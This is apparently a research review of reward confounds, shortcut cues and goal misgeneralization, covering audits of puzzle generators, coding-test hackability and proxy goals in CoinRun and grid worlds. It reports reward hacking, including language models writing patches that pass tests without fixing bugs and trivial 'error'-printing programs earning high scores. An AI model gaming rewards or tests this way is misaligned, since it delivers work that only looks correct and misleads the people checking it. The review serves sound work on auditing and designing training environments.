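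A model can also fail when the environment has none of these faults. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model that learned to solve generated string puzzles step by step but often fell back on brute-force guessing when the puzzles became harder.

### Tests of puzzle generators for confounds

Some cues to the answer follow from the logic of a puzzle. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) examines puzzles in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The number of rules predicts the answer because, in simple logic, adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable. In one set of puzzles, "true" was the more likely answer when there were more than 40 rules. The average length of the rules can also predict the answer.

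*RobustLR* (2022) reduces the problem by generating similar numbers of true and false statements for each list of rules. If the numbers are exactly equal, no property of the rules alone can predict the answer, including properties the auditor hasn't considered. The auditor then only has to check the statements and how they combine with the rules. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes similar precautions in a generator for reinforcement learning. The generator creates random words for each puzzle, shuffles the order of the rules and answer options, and makes statements unprovable by altering a randomly chosen rule. These measures prevent many cues but do not detect those that remain.

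Two benchmarks from 2026 include such tests. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) built *PetriBench*, which generates puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams where tokens move between places according to fixed rules. They balanced the "yes" and "no" answers and checked that simple surface statistics did not reliably separate them.

In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) audited 13 text-task generators in more detail, using 600 items from each. They trained simple classifiers on the answer options, the question, or the words of the case to be decided. For the eight yes-or-no tasks, they also looked for the cutoffs in text length and number of lines that best predicted the answer. On the yes-or-no tasks, none of these partial-input tests was right more than 52.7 percent of the time.

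One of those tasks, which is to judge whether a call to a software tool is valid, nevertheless has a large shortcut. A rule that only checks the call against the tool's schema, the formal description of the inputs it accepts, is right 91.7 percent of the time. Counting words can't reveal this shortcut, because it depends on whether the call matches the schema.

The researchers also found shortcuts they could reduce. In a scheduling task, a simple check of hours, seats or equipment identified 60 percent of the impossible bookings at the two harder levels. A revised generator lowered that share to 30 percent at one level and 15 percent at the other.

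Both benchmarks are for testing models, not training them. Stojanovski and colleagues don't report testing the generators in Reasoning Gym for answer balance or cue correlation, and no one else appears to have published such a test.

The closest published audit of training data covers GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question hides a passage from a real document and offers it as the correct option. A language model wrote the wrong options, so writing style could reveal the answer. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, trained a classifier on five surface statistics, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUC across 315,499 options was 0.562, where 0.5 is chance.

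For questions about computer code, the AUC was 0.416. In the ten of these questions that Xin inspected, every wrong option was a copy of the correct code with one small change, such as "<" instead of ">". Xin concludes that the classifier had little to learn from such similar options. But an AUC below 0.5 also indicates a pattern, because reversing the classifier's ranking would give 0.584. Options from the same question may have ended up in both the training and test data. The classifier could then have learned that a piece of code was wrong and misjudged its nearly identical correct version. An auditor can prevent this by putting all the options of a question in either the training data or the test data.

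Xin also trained one small model on the original questions and another on paraphrased ones, and found no sign that the first relied more on writing style. However, both models answered only 28 to 30 percent of the original test questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 percent, so neither had learned much.

### Tags that triggered needless searches

A cue can become associated with an action as well as an answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an irrelevant tag led models to search the web needlessly. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 math problems, and the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it used its tools.

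Searching helped with the factual questions, which all carried the tag, so training reinforced searching for facts and searching whenever the tag appeared equally.

A tag that looked like a web index entry had the largest effect, raising the rate of searches on simple math problems from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.4 to 83.0 percent, because the model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. A test that scored only final answers would have missed the extra searches.

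An auditor could have found this confound before training by comparing the tag with the type of question, since their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. Comparing the tag with return would have revealed much less. By the end of training, the model answered about 75 percent of factual questions and 50 percent of math problems correctly, so the mutual information between tag and return was only about 0.05 bits.

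The researchers then varied how consistently the factual questions came with a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

| Share of cues on factual questions | Extra searches on hard math problems | Extra searches on simple math problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
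| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect almost disappeared at 70 percent, although an audit would still have easily detected the correlation. If 500 questions carried the cue, the z-test would give 8.9. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model per setting, for only 30 steps.

To remove the habit, they changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call cost half a point:

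reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3 percent of the math problems, with or without the tag, and its accuracy did not drop. However, the method depends on the judge being accurate. If the judge wrongly rejects two useful searches, a correct answer gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer with no searches, so a mistaken judge can replace a confound with a faulty reward.

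### Identical scores as a warning sign

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 147 environments, where teams of up to nine copies of the model worked on tasks such as software development and data analysis. Every one to three days during training, they checked records from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for errors, impossible rewards and suspicious patterns in the scores. They made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories.

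One of their checks looks for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. Many of the environments grade a program on hundreds of cases, so independently written programs rarely get identical scores. A cluster suggests that many sessions found the same trivial answer. In one task, which was to write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. An interpreter that only printed "error" earned this score, which was 75 percent of the best honest result.

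This check works only if scores can take many values. In a yes-or-no puzzle, every attempt scores either 0 or 1, so the auditor can't learn anything from identical scores and has to count the replies instead. The check also can't find a trivial answer until the model has started using it.

The researchers also reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment. In a graphics task, the expected output for one function was a report of failure in 93 percent of the visible cases. The top three scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80 percent of each came from a version of the function that always reported failure. The best program without such a shortcut scored 0.37.

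Constant answers of this kind earned much of the score in 16 environments. The usual fix was to subtract what a trivial answer would earn. For tasks that sort valid inputs from invalid ones, they used Youden's J:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

The score is the share of valid inputs accepted plus the share of invalid inputs rejected, minus 1. A program that rejects everything therefore gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if 93 percent of the inputs are invalid. A coin flip also gets 0 on average, and a perfect program gets 1. Another environment multiplied the two shares, which gave 0 for a constant answer but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation of that environment, random guessing scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working program.

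Zarov and colleagues recommend testing constant, empty and do-nothing replies in every environment and making sure they score about zero. An auditor can do this before training, without a model. For a puzzle generator, it takes only a few thousand puzzles and a list of common answers.

The audit also found rewards that were too low. When an environment crashes and returns a score of zero, the model is trained as if its work were bad. Zarov and colleagues note that these false zeros correlate with what the model was doing, so they bias training instead of only adding noise. They describe no checks for confounds, such as a word in the task that predicts the right answer.

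### Checking rewards by running the code

In a typical coding task, the model must fix a bug in an existing program. It earns the reward if its proposed change to the code, called a patch, passes a set of tests. The reward is faulty if the tests accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this can happen in 49 tasks from a widely used benchmark.

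A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the tests on these patches, then ran each passing patch and the known correct fix on the same 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix.

By this measure, 22.4 percent of the tasks were hackable. The figure would have been 28.6 percent without the comparison, which excluded three tasks where the only passing patches were the correct fix. A stronger model found passing patches with different behavior in 57.8 percent of the tasks, so the rate depends on the model searching for patches as well as on the tests.

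A patch can behave differently from the correct fix and still be right. Rajan applied the same comparison to 873 successful attempts from a set that other researchers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4 percent, the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model then classified many of these differences as harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and 6.9 percent of the 873 patches as wrong.

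Rajan also tested whether correlations could replace this work. Across 134 AI systems, success rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the stronger model could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because some tasks are easier to pass by any means, honest or not, so the gap alone doesn't show that the systems were exploiting weak tests. Among tasks that the stronger model could pass at all, the gap between hackable tasks and the rest was modest, and it appeared only after Rajan combined three rounds of attacks. Rajan concludes that such a correlation can't validate an audit on its own.

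Language-model judges were not a reliable substitute either. When Rajan asked a model to write additional tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9 percent of the tests rejected the correct fix. Another model judged whether the new tests worked. Rajan could check 61 of its approvals by running the code, and only 31 were right.

Rajan altered correct outputs in 40 scientific tasks, for example by shuffling rows or replacing values, and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results. An auditor could test a puzzle verifier the same way, by giving it thousands of answers with known errors and counting how many it accepts. This is simpler for puzzles because the generator already supplies the correct answer. The auditor could also check whether the verifier rejects correct answers in unusual formats. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4 percent of 138 difficult coding tasks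 rejected correct solutions.

These measurements show what the tests reward, but not how much this harms a model. Rajan cites one controlled training experiment in which leaky tests made only a 0.20-point difference on new tasks, and writes of the audit itself, "we make no training claim".

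## Whether a measured correlation predicts what the agent learns

A correlation between a proxy and the reward shows only that an agent could pursue the proxy. A cue correlation of 0.996 accompanied a failure in Pong, while one of about 0.98 was harmless in CoinRun. The amount of reward an agent gives up in training by pursuing the proxy is a better predictor, but the training method and network design also affect which goal the agent learns.

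### Counting the levels that separate two goals

The formal definition of distinguishing levels by Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses two reward functions, R for the intended goal and R̃ for the proxy. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under R, and let argmax stand for the set of policies with the highest expected return. A level is non-distinguishing if

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ),

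which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. With C = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger C, levels where the proxy costs only a little can fall outside both.

Because the definition requires only "at least one" such policy, a level can count as distinguishing even if a particular agent loses no reward on it. In a maze where walls cut off the corner, no policy can earn anything from the goal "go to the corner". All policies then tie for best at that goal, including those that avoid the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing if the mouse can reach the cheese. But an agent that heads for the corner might still reach the cheese by chance.

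Suppose that a share α of training levels and a share β of later levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. As before, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy on the later levels but falls more than βC short of the best intended return there.

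The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, it pursues the proxy and loses nothing. In each distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is best for the proxy but loses more than C. It can lose at most 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. In later use, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. With α and ε both at 0.01, β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in later use.

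The best agents in the original CoinRun study solved 98 percent of levels, so their ε was roughly 0.02. The theorem allows such agents to pursue the proxy if at most 2 percent of levels are distinguishing, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### Why the share is more informative than a correlation

Two generators can have the same cue correlation but give an agent very different incentives to abandon the proxy. In the earlier example, CoinRun levels are 100 tiles long and the agent's position is sampled evenly along them. The first generator in the table puts the coin at the end 99 percent of the time and anywhere in the level otherwise. The second always puts it somewhere in the last 20 tiles. Suppose an agent that runs right misses half of the coins that are not at the end.

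| Position of the coin | Correlation between distance to coin and distance to wall | Coins away from the end | Average loss from running right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, in 1% of levels | 0.98 | 1% | 0.05 of 10 points |
| Last 20 tiles, in every level | 0.98 | 95% | 4.75 of 10 points |

The two generators produce the same correlation because it depends on squared distances, so the first generator's few coins far from the wall count as much as the second's many coins close to it. But the reward depends only on whether the agent collects the coin, so an agent that runs right would lose very little of its return with the first generator and almost half with the second.

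An auditor needs more information to compute the share than to compute a correlation, because the share requires a named proxy and a way to find the best behavior for it. In a maze with one piece of cheese, a standard shortest-path algorithm is enough. Keys and Chests, the game in which agents learned to hoard keys, is harder because the best order of collection depends on discounting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared 21,600 orders to find the best possible return in a level. Even in the simpler mazes, they classified levels only approximately, by checking whether the cheese was away from the corner.

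If no such algorithm exists, an auditor could train an agent on the proxy's reward and score it on the intended reward. This measures the average loss directly and accounts for coins the agent collects by accident, but it is a suggestion rather than an established procedure. Each proxy needs its own agent, so it makes sense to use correlations to choose which proxies to test.

### Experiments with rare distinguishing levels

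Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels was enough for a large improvement. Langosco and colleagues found that larger shares helped further, but they did not test any shares between zero and 2 percent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 0.001 to 10 percent in three environments where a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 grid with random walls. For each environment, they wrote one generator that makes mostly distinguishing levels and one that makes mostly non-distinguishing levels, then mixed their output. The agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and then played 256 distinguishing levels. The table gives results for ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution.

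| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | about 10% |

With smaller shares, agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. So they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

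The true shares were slightly lower than the nominal ones because about 7 percent of the mazes with randomly placed cheese had no path to it, and an unsolvable maze gives no signal against the proxy. A nominal share of 10 percent was really about 9.3 percent.

A 2 percent share of distinguishing levels was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun but not in two of the three grid worlds, so no single share is safe for all generators. The threshold also depends on how long the agent trains. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should reduce ε. With even smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still gave worse results than most regret-based curricula achieved in 200 million.

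### Curricula that search for costly levels

If an agent ignores the cheese, it has high regret in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so a regret-based curriculum replays those mazes more often. In its ideal form, this training minimizes the worst-case regret:

minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G^R(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over levels and G^R is the best possible average return minus that of π. Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best intended return in later use, whichever levels occur there.

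If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum falls at most ε short of the optimal return in any level, however rare. The share α does not appear in the theorem, but the curriculum must be able to find the high-regret levels, and the reward must be correct there. The guarantee can be weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level.

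In practice, curricula did better than ordinary training in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested taught the agent the intended goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The most successful method was a version of ACCEL that was given the exact best return for each level. ACCEL replays levels and makes random edits to them. This version remained robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

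The best possible return in a level is rarely known exactly, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return in them by chance, and the estimate was too low. This made the regret look small, so the curriculum did not favor those levels, which would have exposed the problem.

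The curriculum also needs a source of distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When edits could move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original generator never produced a distinguishing level. An audit of that generator would have given the same result with either set of edits.

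Selecting levels for low return instead of high regret does not work. In Cheese in the Corner, a curriculum that did this filled about 80 percent of its list with unsolvable mazes for most of the shares tested, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

### Moving the goal only a short distance

A designer can move the goal slightly in every level instead of moving it far away in a few. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of the level was enough. Shah and colleagues drew the coin's position from 80, 90 and 100 percent of the level's length and averaged their results over ten training runs.

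A similar change worked less well in the maze game by Langosco and colleagues, where agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

These results are harder to predict than they look, because widening the region creates a new proxy. Going to the corner no longer earns full reward, but going to the corner region and then looking for the cheese does. By the formal definition, no training level distinguishes this second proxy from the intended goal. The same is true in CoinRun of running to the last fifth of the level and then looking for the coin, yet those agents learned to collect coins everywhere. An auditor who tested only the original proxy would find many distinguishing levels in both games and miss the remaining ambiguity.

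Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two approaches by keeping most cheese in the corner and moving the rest only within a region around it. Ordinary training did poorly at every region size they tried, while agents trained with regret-based curricula sometimes learned the intended goal.

Situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can also be rare within an episode. In a grid world by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect the agent but give no points. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, when collecting shields is useful. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests, even after destroying all the monsters, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps was enough to remove the difference. The 25-step agents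 did not pursue only shields, so the goal an agent learns can lie between the intended one and the proxy.

### Why equal correlations lead to different goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in Cheese on a Dish, where the agent sees a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish. The comparison varied the number of dish grids without changing how often the cheese and dish were in the same place. With a single dish grid, even ordinary training was somewhat robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

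The extra grids only make the dish easier for the network to use. They add no information, so the mutual information between the dish's position and reward stays the same. An audit that described each level by its objects' positions would give identical results for a generator that led the agent to learn the intended goal and one that did not.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because its features are simpler or suit the network better, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. They attribute the agents' hoarding of keys to density, but they did not test density separately.

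Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. In the permeable-wall test by Langosco and colleagues, the critic's estimate of future return in a typical episode peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent kept moving right. If the actor, the part of the agent that chooses the moves, had shared the critic's preference, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. An auditor who predicted that the agent would value the end wall would therefore have mispredicted its behavior, even though the prediction was right about the critic.

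### Coins collected by accident

To check a prediction about what an agent has learned, an auditor needs to know how often the agent would succeed without pursuing the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. This figure alone doesn't show that the agent usually pursued the coin, because it could have collected some coins without pursuing them.

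The baseline program chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, and it collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. If it played as many levels as the agent, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is about 12 standard errors, which is too large to be chance. But the difference doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. The agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived longer and ran into more coins. In one recorded level, it jumped against the right wall and ignored a coin behind it.

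In the same study, another agent explored 50 of the test levels without rewards. The study's algorithm, ACE, used what the agent saw to produce two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one, which was to get the coin, from a pair of images. After training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70 percent of coins and turned back for coins it had passed. Agents that ignore the coin and agents that seek it can therefore score as little as 13 points apart.

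A fairer baseline uses an agent with the same skills, as in the invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than in their own invisible-coin baseline, even when the coin had never moved during training, so the agents may have been weakly attracted to it. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

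### Changing one feature after training

The most direct way to test a prediction is to train an agent, change only the suspected feature and measure what happens. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made more than 224 such changes to Atari games by altering values in the games' memory. In the altered Pong, for example, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stop. In Space Invaders, the protective shields move by one to three pixels.

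Most of these changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. A lower score in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. To check that the games had not become harder, the researchers had more than 120 people practice one game each, then play both the original and a modified version. Across 15 games, people's scores rose in 13 and fell in two, *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Agents that used decision trees and a list of objects did better, with drops below 30 percent in nine games.

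Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where there was already evidence that agents followed the opponent's paddle. In other games, a lower score does not show that the agent competently pursues something else, because it may be confused by a scene it has never encountered, even if people find that scene easy.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent is pursuing some goal or only following a fixed rule for each observation. It compares how probable the agent's path is in each case. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is more realistic to watch the agent and score it on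 the suspected proxy.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, apply the method to a platform game with 93 adjustable parameters. Their 34 pairs of training and test settings change the game's appearance but not its rules or rewards. For an agent without memory, appearance can affect behavior only through

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s),

where the sum covers all images o. O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game displays state s as image o under the visual settings ξ, and π(a | o) is the probability that the agent responds with action a. Any difference in expected return between two settings must therefore come from how the agent reacts to the new images.

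Changes to the background or lighting often made agents fail almost completely, while changes to the agent's appearance did much less harm. If each of these features had a single value in training, they would all have zero entropy and no defined correlation with reward, so an audit could not have ranked the background above the agent's appearance.

The study also shows why return alone is a poor measure. After some changes, agents kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. An agent that fails in both training and test has almost no gap between its returns. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore also record distance, progress toward the goal and success.

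### How many warnings are false alarms

An audit can flag dozens of constant or strongly correlated features, and some of them will be harmless. In Cheese on a Dish with a single dish grid, for example, ordinary training was fairly robust even though the cheese and the dish were almost always in the same place. To interpret a warning, a designer would need to know how often features like the flagged one lead agents to learn the wrong goal.

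In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on what fraction of the features that are fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary later. They noted that many of their own examples were designed to produce the failure, so they are little evidence of how common it is. The newer tests don't measure this fraction either. For their comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose changes that lowered most agents' scores, so 10 out of 15 doesn't estimate how often a random change would have that effect. The 34 pairs in KAGE-Bench were also selected.

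Whether a feature appears to cause failure depends on how it is varied. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model asked for the value of each variable and then answered. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. This tested prompting rather than training, but if a puzzle generator always used the same number of unknowns, an auditor who tested only larger numbers could wrongly conclude that fixing the number was harmless.

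To estimate fairly how often a generator's fixed features lead agents to the wrong goal, researchers could list all of those features and draw some at random, whether or not they look suspicious. For each one, they would choose the new values in advance, test several trained agents and compare the results with a chance baseline. If 6 of 30 features led to the wrong goal, the estimate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 39 percent. The same experiment could include features with different measured correlations, to test whether failure is more likely when an audit finds a higher correlation. This design is a suggestion, and its results would apply only to the generator, training method and network tested.
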